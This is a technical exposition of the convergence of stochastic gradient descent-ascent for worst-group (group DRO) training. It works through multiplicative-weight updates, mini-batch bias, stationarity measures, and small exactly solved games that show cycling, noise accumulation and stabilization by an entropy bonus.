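# Convergence of stochastic gradient descent-ascent for worst-group training with convex and non-convex losses

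## The worst-group problem, the two updates and the measures of convergence

Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), fits one model to several known groups of data and tries to minimize its highest expected loss over those groups. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, and a model can do this while failing badly on a group with few examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of bird photographs, Waterbirds, to study this failure. Of its 4,795 training examples, 56 show a waterbird against a land background. A model that relies only on the background gets those 56 wrong, but these errors barely change its average loss.

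The usual training method alternates two small steps. One changes the model to lower a weighted sum of the group losses. The other raises the same sum by moving weight towards the groups with the highest losses. Both steps use noisy estimates from a few examples, so the method is a form of stochastic gradient descent-ascent (SGDA). Because the two steps push the same quantity in opposite directions, it is not obvious that the method converges, and its behaviour depends heavily on the step sizes.

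### The objective

Write θ for the model's parameters, m for the number of groups and L_g(θ) for the expected loss of group g. The worst-group loss is

Φ(θ) = max_g L_g(θ),

and group DRO looks for the θ that minimizes Φ. The maximum is awkward for gradient methods, since it depends on one group at a time and switches abruptly from one to another. An equivalent form replaces the choice of a group with a choice of weights:

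Φ(θ) = max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

where q ranges over the simplex, the set of all lists of m non-negative weights that sum to one. The two maxima agree because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, and it equals that number when all the weight sits on the worst group. With group losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, equal weights give 1.17, weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5) give 1.5, and only (0, 0, 1) gives 2.0. Training is now a game over the function F(θ, q) = Σ_g q_g L_g(θ). The model player minimizes F over θ, and an adversary maximizes it over q.

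In practice, L_g is the average loss over the training examples of group g. Convergence results apply to that training objective, and Sagawa and colleagues found that a network can minimize it almost perfectly and still do badly on a group at test time.

Training once with well-chosen fixed weights is not a general substitute for solving the game. For convex losses (those that never curve downwards), Sagawa and colleagues prove under mild conditions that the worst-group solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some weights q. But those weights depend on the solution, so finding them is no easier than solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In a counterexample with two data points, the worst-group solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimizing the weighted loss for any fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

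### One iteration of the algorithm

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a current θ and a current q. Write f(θ; z) for the loss on a single example z. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw a group g at random, each with probability 1/m.
2. Draw an example z from group g and compute its loss f(θ; z).
3. Multiply the weight q_g by exp(η_q f(θ; z)) and leave the other weights alone.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
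5. Replace θ by θ − η_θ q_g ∇f(θ; z), using the new weight q_g.

The numbers η_q and η_θ are the two step sizes, and η_q/η_θ is the timescale ratio.

Suppose there are three groups with equal weights and a model with a single parameter, currently θ = 1. The step sizes are η_q = 0.5 and η_θ = 0.1, large enough to make the changes visible. The draw gives group 3 and an example with loss ½(θ − 3)², which equals 2.0 at θ = 1. Multiplying the third weight by exp(0.5 × 2.0) = 2.718 raises it from 0.333 to 0.906. The weights now add up to 1.573, and rescaling gives (0.212, 0.212, 0.576). The slope of the loss at θ = 1 is −2, so the model step moves θ to 1 + 0.1 × 0.576 × 2 = 1.115.

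Groups 1 and 2 have lost weight although the algorithm did not sample them. If the next draw gives group 1 and an example with loss 0.5, the weights become (0.257, 0.200, 0.543), so group 1 gains weight despite its low loss. The weights come to reflect the order of the groups' losses only over many draws. Before rescaling, the logarithm of each weight rises on average by η_q L_g(θ)/m per iteration, so groups with higher losses gain weight relative to the others.

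Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, include an extra factor of m in both the weight step and the model step to compensate for the 1/m chance of drawing a given group. The method is otherwise the same, since dividing both step sizes by m gives back the original steps and leaves the timescale ratio unchanged. However, step sizes can't be compared directly between papers that include this factor and papers that don't.

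An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, which is one reason their algorithm updates the group weights gradually. Its running time differs from that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent by less than 5%. For their neural network experiments, they modified the five steps above. For images they used batches of 128 examples and added momentum to the model step, and for text they used batches of 32 and the AdamW optimizer. A proof about the five steps therefore does not cover those runs exactly.

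### Where the multiplicative update comes from

The exponential in step 3 looks arbitrary. In fact it is what a gradient ascent step turns into under a particular measure of distance between weightings. Let v_g be the estimated loss of group g. Because F is linear in q, the list of these estimates is also the estimated gradient of F with respect to q. An ascent step should raise Σ_g q_g v_g while keeping q near the current weights p. If the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures nearness, the new weights maximize

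η_q Σ_g q_g v_g − Σ_g q_g ln(q_g / p_g)

over the simplex. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every q_g must equal the same constant c, the Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the weights sum to one:

η_q v_g − ln(q_g / p_g) − 1 = c.

Solving for the weight gives q_g = p_g exp(η_q v_g) × exp(−1 − c). The last factor is the same for every group, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, leaving the multiplicative-weight update. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) obtain the update in this form and identify it with Hedge, a standard online-learning algorithm.

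With half the squared Euclidean distance in place of the KL term, the new weights are the point of the simplex nearest to p + η_q v. The two rules can give quite different results. For example, with equal starting weights, estimated losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, and η_q = 0.5, the multiplicative rule gives (0.227, 0.292, 0.481). The Euclidean rule adds 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 to the weights and then subtracts 0.583 from each so that they sum to 1. This gives (0, 0.25, 0.75), with no weight on the first group.

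A multiplicative update never sets a positive weight to zero, but it can be slow to increase a small one. Suppose one of two groups has a weight of 0.001 and a loss that exceeds the other's by 1. With η_q = 0.01, the Euclidean rule needs about 100 steps to make the weights equal, and the multiplicative rule needs about 690. The multiplicative rule's advantage is its mild dependence on the number of groups, m. The KL divergence of any weighting from equal weights is at most ln m, and the error analysis involves the largest entry of v, whereas the Euclidean analysis involves the length of v, which can grow like √m. The convergence guarantees for convex losses use this property.

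### Alternating and simultaneous updates

The update is alternating because step 5 uses the weight that steps 3 and 4 have just changed. A simultaneous update computes both new values from the old pair (θ, q). In the worked example, it would use the old weight of 1/3 and move θ to 1.067 instead of 1.115.

The literature on group DRO contains both forms, sometimes under the same name. Soma and colleagues restate the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues with the old weight in the model step and prove a bound for that version with convex losses. Zhang and colleagues also evaluate both gradients at the same pair. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends group DRO to uncertainty about the data within each group, and its algorithm keeps the alternating order, updating the weights before the model. *Smoothing Meets Perturbation* (Li,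 Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) covers general minimax problems and presents an alternating method that updates the minimizing variable first.

Practical training usually alternates the two updates. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) points out that most of the theory treats simultaneous updates because they are simpler to analyse. In *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved that, for problems with strong curvature in both variables, alternating updates converge near a solution at a nearly optimal rate and simultaneous updates converge much more slowly. Group DRO has no curvature in q, so this advantage does not automatically carry over.

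### What a mini-batch provides

A mini-batch is a small random sample of examples. In *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025) make the standard assumption that each example gives a gradient estimate for both variables that is correct on average (unbiased) and has variance at most σ². Averaging over M independent examples reduces this bound to σ²/M, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error.

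For group DRO, σ² depends heavily on how the examples in a batch are spread over the groups. Zhang and colleagues compare two designs. If the batch holds one example from every group, the estimate for q is the list of m losses, and the estimate for θ is the weighted sum of m gradients. If the batch holds a single example from a random group g, the estimate for q has m f(θ; z) in position g and zeros elsewhere, and the estimate for θ is m q_g ∇f(θ; z). Both designs are unbiased, but the second is far noisier. Suppose all examples in a group have the same loss L. The first design then estimates that group's loss correctly every time, while the second gives mL with probability 1/m and zero otherwise, which has variance (m − 1)L². With three groups and L = 2, the second design's estimate is either 0 or 6, and its variance is 8.

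A group absent from the batch thus gets an estimated loss of zero. Its multiplier is exp(0) = 1, and rescaling then lowers its weight whenever the other groups have positive losses. In the single-example design, the factor m compensates for this when the group does appear. Mini-batch code may lack that correction. The published implementation *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO* computes a loss for each group from the batch, multiplies the weights accordingly and then takes the model step with the new weights on the same batch. If such code averages the losses within each group and counts an absent group as zero, the group's estimated loss is too low on average, by a fraction equal to the share of batches that do not contain it.

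About 22% of batches of 128 drawn from the whole Waterbirds dataset would contain no waterbird on land. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues also used, the smallest of six groups has 1,521 of 206,175 examples, and about 79% of batches of 32 would miss it. The weights would then be biased against rare groups, which often have high losses. Drawing all groups with equal probability reduces the 79% to 0.3%, and *experiments.algorithms.groupDRO* stops with an error unless the user has selected that kind of sampling.

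A further complication is that the weight step and the model step share their examples. In a simultaneous update, this correlates the errors in the two estimates, but each estimate is still unbiased given the past. In an alternating update, it biases the model step, because the new weight is higher when the drawn example has a high loss. Suppose group 3 in the worked example has two equally likely examples. At θ = 1, one has loss 2.0 and slope −2, and the other has loss 0.5 and slope 1. The new weight is 0.576 after drawing the first and 0.391 after drawing the second, so the expected weighted slope is −0.38. The expected slope would be −0.24 if a separate example from the group had set the weight. The bias shrinks in proportion to η_q, but a proof that assumes unbiased gradients needs extra work to cover this version.

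Reusing examples for several iterations causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues identified this gap in the analysis of a 2022 method by Haghtalab and colleagues, which drew one example per group and used those examples for m iterations. After the first few iterations, θ depends on the examples, so their losses are no longer unbiased estimates of the expected losses.

### The shape of the objective

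For a fixed model, F is linear in q. It is therefore concave but has no curvature, so the best q may not be unique and can jump when the model changes slightly. Take two groups and a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, with L_1 = 1 + θ and L_2 = 1 − θ. The worst-group loss is Φ(θ) = 1 + |θ|. The best weights for the adversary are (1, 0) when θ is slightly above zero and (0, 1) when it is slightly below. At zero, where Φ has a kink, every weighting is equally good. Such ties are hard to avoid because the minimum of Φ often lies on one. If a single group were strictly worst at the minimum, a small step could lower its loss, unless that loss were already at a minimum of its own.

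Convergence proofs sort problems by a handful of properties:

- A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The squared error of a linear model is convex in the model's parameters.
- A function is non-convex if this fails somewhere, as it does for (θ² − 1)², which has two valleys with a hump between them. The losses of neural networks are generally non-convex.
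- A function is smooth with constant ℓ if its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the change in its argument. The function (ℓ/2)θ² qualifies, and |θ| does not, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1.
- A function of q is strongly concave with constant μ > 0 if it remains concave after one adds (μ/2)‖q‖². An example is −(μ/2)‖q‖² itself.
- The condition number κ is ℓ/μ. For −50a² − ½b² it is 100, since the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in the other.
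- A function satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, in its form for maximization, if its squared gradient length is at least 2μ times the distance from its maximum value. As a function of both a and b, −½a² does so with μ = 1, although it is flat in b and so not strongly concave.
- A function is weakly convex with constant ρ if adding (ρ/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex. The larger of θ² − 1 and 1 − θ² has a hump at zero and kinks at ±1, but adding θ² makes it convex.

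Lin and colleagues show that if F is smooth with constant ℓ, Φ is weakly convex with the same constant, even when the group losses are non-convex. So Φ can have kinks and humps, but only limited ones. If F were also strongly concave in q, the best q would be unique and would move at most κ times as far as θ does, and Φ would be smooth with constant 2κℓ.

One can obtain strong concavity by subtracting a penalty on q. In the two-group example, subtracting (μ/2)‖q − (½, ½)‖² with μ at most 2 turns Φ into 1 + θ²/μ for |θ| up to μ/2, and into 1 + |θ| − μ/4 beyond that. This replaces the kink with a smooth quadratic region. A smaller μ stays closer to the original problem but narrows this region and increases κ.

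The PŁ condition is weaker than strong concavity, but the unpenalized problem does not satisfy it with any fixed constant. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses that differ by δ. The squared gradient along the simplex is δ²/2, and the objective is δ/2 below its maximum. The ratio of the squared gradient to this gap is δ, which goes to zero as the losses become equal. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) places the PŁ condition within a wider family, the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequalities, which use other powers of the gap.

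### Measuring how close a method has come

For convex losses, the natural measure is the worst-group gap, Φ(θ̂) − min_θ Φ(θ), where θ̂ is the model that the method returns. The minimum is unknown during training, so Zhang and colleagues bound a quantity that also involves the returned weights q̂:

max_q F(θ̂, q) − min_θ F(θ, q̂).

This bound is never smaller than the worst-group gap, because the lowest loss under the fixed weights q̂ cannot exceed the lowest worst-group loss. In the two-group example, let θ̂ = 0.1 and q̂ = (0.6, 0.4). The worst-group loss is 1.1 and its minimum is 1, so the gap is 0.1. The lowest loss under q̂ is 0.8, at θ = −1, so the bound is 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3.

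For non-convex losses, finding even an approximate global minimum of Φ is intractable in general. Convergence results therefore concern points where Φ is nearly flat. When Φ is differentiable, an ε-stationary point is one where ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ ≤ ε. This definition is too strict when Φ has kinks. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with Φ(θ) = |θ|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. For any ε below 1, only θ = 0 qualifies, and θ = 10⁻⁹ misses the threshold by as much as θ = 1 does.

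The usual remedy is to measure the gradient of a smoothed function, the Moreau envelope:

Φ_λ(θ) = min_w [Φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖²/(2λ)].

With λ = ½, the envelope of |θ| is θ² when |θ| ≤ ½ and |θ| − ¼ further out. Its slope near zero is 2θ, which now shrinks as θ approaches the solution, so θ is ε-stationary whenever |θ| ≤ ε/2. (Apart from the constant 1, this is the same bowl that the penalty on the weights produced with μ = 1.) For a general weakly convex Φ with constant ρ, the convention is λ = 1/(2ρ). If the envelope's gradient at θ has length at most ε, then some point within ε/(2ρ) of θ has a subgradient of Φ (a generalized slope that also exists at kinks) of length at most ε. Optimization stationarity means a small gradient of Φ or, where Φ has kinks, of its envelope.

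None of this bounds the loss itself. If Φ(θ) = 100(θ² − 1)², the point θ = 0 is exactly stationary with a loss of 100, while the minimum is 0. A stationary point can be a poor local minimum, a saddle point or, as here, a local maximum. If Φ were convex on a region of diameter D, a gradient of length ε would limit the worst-group gap to εD, but non-convex losses have no such limit.

Some papers instead use game stationarity, which requires of a pair (θ, q) that ∇_θ F(θ, q) is small and that the adversary can gain little, to first order, by moving q within the simplex. To measure the second part, Lin and colleagues use the distance a projected ascent step would move q, while Li and colleagues use the part of the gradient in q that the constraints do not cancel. The choice makes a big difference for multiplicative weights. Suppose the losses are 1 and 0 and the weights are 1 − 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹.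 A projected step moves the weights by about 10⁻⁹, so the pair easily passes Lin and colleagues' test. Under Li and colleagues' measure, the residual is 0.71, because both weights are positive and the constraints cancel only the average of the two losses. Since multiplicative weights never reach zero, they cannot pass Li and colleagues' test at small ε unless all group losses are nearly equal.

Optimization stationarity is the stronger requirement, and Li and colleagues complain that the literature often fails to distinguish it from game stationarity. For example, let L_1 = 1 + θ²/2 and L_2 = 1 − θ²/2, with equal weights and θ = 0.01. The weighted gradient is zero and the losses differ by only 0.0001, so both game residuals are below 10⁻⁴. But Φ(θ) = 1 + θ²/2 has a slope of 0.01, which is over a hundred times larger. This matches a general result of Lin and colleagues that, when the objective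 is concave in q, guaranteeing optimization stationarity of order ε requires game stationarity of order ε². If the objective is strongly concave in q, the game tolerance only needs to be smaller than ε by a factor of order κ.

If the objective is not concave in the adversary's variable, the adversary can be far from its maximum even at an exactly game-stationary pair. Dong and colleagues construct a stationary pair with an objective value of 0 where the adversary could have reached 12.5. This cannot happen in group DRO because F is linear in q, so at an exactly game-stationary pair all the weight is on groups with the highest loss.

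## Small examples solved exactly: cycling, noise and the ratio of step sizes

In the simplest games on which descent-ascent fails, each player controls a single number, so a few lines of algebra fully describe the method's behavior. One such game is enough to refute a claim that the method always converges, and it usually shows why the method fails. It can't establish a convergence rate for a whole class of problems or show how often neural networks meet the conditions that cause the failure.

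### Cycling in the game f = xy

Let f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to minimize f and the other chooses y to maximize it. The only solution is (0, 0). A simultaneous update with step size η replaces (x, y) with (x − ηy, y + ηx). When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by the factor 1 + η² at every step, for any η and any starting point.

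An alternating update computes x⁺ = x − ηy and then y⁺ = y + ηx⁺. It leaves x² + y² − ηxy unchanged. To see this, use y⁺ − ηx⁺ = y and x⁺ + ηy = x:

(x⁺)² + y⁺(y⁺ − ηx⁺) = (x⁺)² + y⁺y = x⁺(x⁺ + ηy) + y² = x⁺x + y² = x² + y² − ηxy.

For η below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse around the solution, and the iterates stay on it forever. (If y moves first, as the weights do in group DRO, the sign of the last term flips and nothing else changes.) With η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the two updates give:

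| Step | Simultaneous (x, y) | x² + y² | Alternating (x, y) | x² + y² − ½xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | 1.56 | (0.75, 0.875) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.375) | 1.95 | (0.313, 1.031) | 1 |
| 4 | (−0.438, 1.5) | 2.44 | (−0.203, 0.930) | 1 |

After 20 steps, the simultaneous iterate is 9.3 away from the solution. The alternating iterate is still about 1 away.

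Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove this difference between the two updates and also analyze the averages of the iterates. The alternating rule gives ηx⁺ = y⁺ − y, so the sum of the x values over T steps telescopes, and their average is (y_T − y_0)/(ηT). Since y stays bounded, the average shrinks like 1/T. In the example above, it is at most 0.10 after 20 steps. The same identity holds for simultaneous updates, but there y_T grows exponentially, so at a fixed step size the average diverges too. Choosing η = 1/√T for a run of known length T prevents this. The distance then grows by a factor of at most √e ≈ 1.65, and the average is at most 2.65/√T times the starting distance. Guarantees for convex losses rely on averaging of this kind.

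Changing the ratio of the step sizes does not stop the cycling. For f = xy, the alternating update with step sizes η_x for x and η_y for y conserves x²/η_x + y²/η_y − xy. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) prove a conservation law of this kind for bilinear games with any number of variables in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, and show that the orbits stay bounded if √(η_x η_y) is small enough (below 2 for f = xy). Raising η_y/η_x only stretches the elliptical orbit. For small steps, the swing in x is about √(η_x/η_y) times the swing in y, so a faster maximizing player keeps x in a narrower range but does not make it converge.

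### What gradient noise adds

Now give each of the two gradients independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Under simultaneous updates, the expected squared distance still grows by the factor 1 + η² and also gains 2η²σ² per step. A run that starts exactly at the solution therefore has an expected squared distance of

2σ²[(1 + η²)^T − 1]

after T steps. With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 10,000, this is 3.44, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.9. Alternating updates avoid the exponential growth but not the noise. The expected value of x² + y² − ηxy rises by exactly 2η²σ² per step, which puts the iterate about 1.4 from the solution after the same 10,000 steps.

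Extragradient is a common remedy for cycling. It takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point and then uses that gradient to move from the original point. Without noise this works: Gidel and colleagues show that it multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. But independent noise in both gradient calls adds 2η²(1 + η²)σ² per step on average, and the two effects balance at a squared distance of

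2σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²).

This is about 2σ² however small η is, because the pull towards the solution and the noise both scale as η². Zheng, Li and So (2026) likewise say in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that the final iterates of stochastic extragradient can fail even on bilinear games.

Zheng and colleagues add a small quadratic, (τ/2)(x² − y²), which makes the objective strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. For f = xy, this stabilizes even plain simultaneous updates. Without noise, the squared distance now changes by the factor (1 − ητ)² + η² per step, which is below 1 when η is less than about 2τ. With noise, the expected squared distance settles near ησ²/τ when η is much smaller than τ, so a smaller step size now gives a smaller error. With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the settled value is about 0.105σ². The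 quadratic leaves the solution of this game at (0, 0), but in general it moves the solution, so they have to trade this bias against stability.

### Two groups under multiplicative weights

The bilinear game becomes a group DRO problem with two groups whose losses are L_1 = θ and L_2 = −θ. The worst-group loss is |θ|, which is minimized at θ = 0. (Adding 1 to both losses gives the earlier example with losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ.) With s = q_1 − q_2, the game is F = sθ. The weights q_1 and q_2 are easiest to follow through u = ½ ln(q_1/q_2), because the multiplicative-weight update adds η_q θ to u, and s = tanh u then gives the weights.

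From here on, ρ stands for the timescale ratio η_q/η_θ instead of a weak-convexity constant. For very small steps, and with time measured so that η_θ steps add up to one unit when their sum is 1, the updates become

θ′ = −s and u′ = ρθ,

where the prime denotes a rate of change. The quantity

V = ρθ²/2 − ½ ln(1 − s²)

then stays constant. Its second term equals ln cosh u, whose derivative with respect to u is s, so V′ = ρθ(−s) + s(ρθ) = 0. That term is also the KL divergence from equal weights to the current weights, so V combines the model's squared error with a distance between weightings. The pair (θ, q) moves around a closed curve.

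With finite simultaneous steps, the pair moves outwards instead. V is a convex function of θ and u, and a simultaneous step runs along the tangent to its level curve, so each step increases V unless it starts at the solution. Bailey and colleagues recount earlier work that found the same behaviour for multiplicative weights in zero-sum games generally, which cycle in continuous time and diverge with simultaneous discrete steps. Alternating steps preserve area in the (θ, u) plane, and integration schemes with this property are known to stay close to the continuous curves for a time that grows exponentially as the steps shrink.

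Near the solution, one of these cycles takes about 2π/√(η_θ η_q) steps, which is roughly 2,000 for η_θ = 0.001 and η_q = 0.01. A training run that stops after 500 steps would cover a quarter of a cycle, and its loss could appear to improve or worsen steadily depending on where the run started.

### Noise accumulates in the logarithm of the weights

Each update adds η_q times an estimated loss to the logarithm of a group's weight, so errors in the estimates accumulate. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, their total contribution to the log weight after T steps has standard deviation η_q σ√T. With η_q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 10,000, this is 0.01 × 1 × 100 = 1. This number of steps is realistic, since the standard Waterbirds runs of Sagawa and colleagues, with 300 epochs in batches of 128, last about 11,000 steps.

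Random sampling of the groups is enough to cause this, even if all examples within a group have the same loss. Suppose two groups both have a loss of 1, and each step draws one example from a random group, as in the five-step algorithm. Each draw from group 1 raises the logarithm of q_1/q_2 by 0.01, and each draw from group 2 lowers it by 0.01. After 10,000 steps, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. A deviation of that size turns equal weights into (0.73, 0.27), although neither group is harder than the other.

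A smaller η_q reduces the effect of noise on the group weights when runs are compared after the same expected change in the weights. If one group's loss exceeds another's by δ, the logarithm of their weight ratio takes 1/(η_q δ) steps to move by 1. Over those steps, noise with standard deviation σ in the estimated loss difference contributes σ√(η_q/δ). For δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this contribution is 0.32 at η_q = 0.01 and 0.03 at η_q = 0.0001, but the smaller step size takes 100,000 steps instead of 1,000.

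*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard update as sensitive to variance when mini-batches cover the groups sparsely. Its method smooths the group losses over time, and *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) also uses a running average of each group's loss in the weight update. A running average makes individual updates less erratic but does little to reduce the accumulated noise, because each batch's error still enters the log-weight almost in full, spread over later steps.

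Using a running average also delays the adversary's response. If the average r follows θ at rate k, then r′ = k(θ − r) and u′ = ρr. Near the solution of the two-group game, the system's growth rates λ satisfy λ³ + kλ² + kρ = 0. Two of the three roots always have a positive real part, so the delay turns closed cycles into outward spirals. Losses that curve upwards can offset this, but the losses here are linear.

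Feedback from the model does not remove the noise either. Because V is convex in θ and u, mean-zero errors raise its expected value at every simultaneous step, on top of the rise without noise. In *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) prove a strong version of this in continuous time for finite games, where each player mixes over a fixed list of actions. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, the corresponding energy grows without limit on average at any noise level. Play leaves any region away from the boundary in finite expected time, and its expected time to return is infinite.

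*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) shows similar behaviour in discrete time with fixed step sizes and randomly drawn actions. The players' strategies are almost always close to a single action, even though their time averages approach equilibrium. Both results assume that each player uses a rule such as multiplicative weights. The game F = sθ with θ between −1 and 1 meets this assumption only if the model player also chooses θ as a difference of two such weights. The results are a close analogy for a model that takes gradient steps, but they do not prove that it behaves the same way.

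### Non-convex losses: every ratio fails

The cycles so far are a borderline case, neither growing nor shrinking in continuous time. A little downward curvature tips the balance. For a constant a > 0, let

L_1 = θ − aθ²/2 and L_2 = −θ − aθ²/2.

The worst-group loss is Φ(θ) = |θ| − aθ²/2. It has a local minimum at θ = 0, rises on both sides until |θ| = 1/a and falls beyond that. With a = 0.5, the barrier is at |θ| = 2 and has height 1.

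No fixed weighting makes θ = 0 even a local minimum of the weighted loss, because that loss, sθ − aθ²/2, has the negative second derivative −a for every choice of q. This is a local version of the two-point counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues, in which the minimum of the weighted loss depends on which data point has the larger weight. They also note that, under regularity conditions, some weighting still makes the worst-group solution a stationary point. Here equal weights do so, but the stationary point is the maximum of the weighted loss. The weights at the solution therefore cannot keep the model there. If anything does, it is the way the weights change when the model moves.

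Under multiplicative weights, they do not change in the right way. The gradient of F with respect to θ is s − aθ, and the rate of change of s = tanh u is (1 − s²)u′, so the continuous-time updates are

θ′ = aθ − s and s′ = ρθ(1 − s²).

Differentiating the same V as before gives

V′ = ρθ(aθ − s) + s s′/(1 − s²) = aρθ² − ρθs + ρθs = aρθ².

This is positive whenever θ is not zero. If θ is zero and the weights are unequal, θ immediately moves away from zero and V increases again. The pair therefore moves away from the solution at every timescale ratio, unless it starts exactly there.

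A faster adversary does not slow the growth. Near the solution, the growth rates are a/2 ± √(a²/4 − ρ), so the oscillation widens like exp(at/2) for any ρ above a²/4. With a = 0.5 and η_θ = 0.01, its width doubles about every 277 steps. A larger ρ does make the initial oscillation in θ narrower. If the weights start at (0.6, 0.4) and the model at θ = 0, the first swing in θ has size 0.2/√ρ, which is 0.02 for ρ = 100 and 0.01 for ρ = 400. Quadrupling ρ therefore delays the oscillation from reaching a given width by one doubling time, about 277 steps.

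The same conclusion holds with finite steps. Near the solution, each alternating update multiplies areas in the (θ, u) plane by 1 + aη_θ, and each simultaneous update multiplies them by 1 + aη_θ + η_θη_q. Both factors exceed 1 for all positive step sizes, so small deviations grow in at least one direction.

The example rules out convergence to this minimum, but not to a stationary point elsewhere, since Φ decreases again once θ has crossed the barrier. It also doesn't cover losses with upward curvature at the solution. If a is negative, V decreases and the pair spirals inwards.

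### Projected Euclidean ascent limits the oscillation

The Euclidean rule, which projects the weights back onto the simplex, behaves differently on the same losses. While s is between −1 and 1, each update adds η_q(L_1 − L_2) = 2η_q θ to s, so s′ = 2ρθ. When s reaches 1 or −1, it stays there until θ changes sign.

The pair starts at θ = 0 and s = 1, with all the weight on group 1. Then θ becomes negative and s starts to fall. The quantity ρθ² + s²/2 begins at ½ and changes at the rate 2aρθ². When ρ is large, this change is small over one swing, so |θ| peaks at approximately 1/√(2ρ). Then s reaches −1 and stops. With all the weight on group 2, θ returns to zero, and the mirror image of the same swing begins.

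Each time s stops at the boundary, 1 or −1, the growth from the previous swing disappears, and the next swing starts from the same point as the last. θ therefore keeps oscillating, with a width of about 1/√(2ρ). With a = 0.5 and ρ = 50, θ stays within about 0.10 of the minimum, and ρ = 5,000 would reduce this to 0.01. Multiplicative weights have no such boundary, so while θ is positive, the logarithm of q_1/q_2 keeps growing even when q_1 is already 0.999. The adversary has to undo all of that growth before the weights can favour group 2.

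Lin and colleagues use projected Euclidean ascent in their convergence proof for non-convex losses, with a maximizing step size much larger than the minimizing one. The example agrees with their result in that a large ratio of these step sizes gives a small error, though not convergence to a point. It also shows that their guarantee doesn't carry over to multiplicative weights if we just replace the ascent update.

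### An entropy bonus restores local stability

Multiplicative weights need something else to pull them back. One option is to add τH(q) to the objective, where H(q) = −Σ_g q_g ln q_g is the entropy of the weights and τ > 0 sets the strength of the term. Entropy is highest at equal weights, and adding it is equivalent to penalizing the KL divergence from equal weights, up to a constant. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) uses a KL penalty of this kind, together with η_q = 0.01, to keep the weights from collapsing onto a single hard group.

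The derivative of H with respect to q_g is −ln q_g − 1. In the update for u, the constants cancel and the bonus contributes −τu:

θ′ = aθ − tanh u and u′ = ρ(θ − τu).

Near the solution, tanh u is approximately u, and the system has the matrix

[a, −1; ρ, −ρτ].

A two-variable linear system returns to zero exactly when the sum of the diagonal entries is negative and the determinant is positive. The sum is a − ρτ and the determinant is ρ(1 − aτ). The solution is therefore locally stable when

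ρτ > a and aτ < 1.

The condition ρτ > a means that the bonus pulls the log-weights back faster than the downward curvature pushes θ away. For a = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, it requires ρ > 5. The condition aτ < 1 ensures that zero is a minimum of the smoothed objective τ ln(2 cosh(θ/τ)) − aθ²/2, which results from maximizing over the weights with the bonus included. The curvature of this objective at zero is 1/τ − a, so if aτ exceeds 1, the smoothing turns the minimum into a maximum, and no timescale ratio can make it stable.

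Finite steps shift the threshold slightly. With η_θ = 0.01 in the same example, ρ must exceed about 5.5 for simultaneous updates but only about 4.98 for alternating updates that start with the weights.

The bonus also limits the effect of noise. With θ fixed, each step multiplies a log-weight's deviation by 1 − η_q τ, so its variance settles near η_q σ²/(2τ) instead of growing without limit. For η_q = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this gives a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 1 after 10,000 steps without the bonus.

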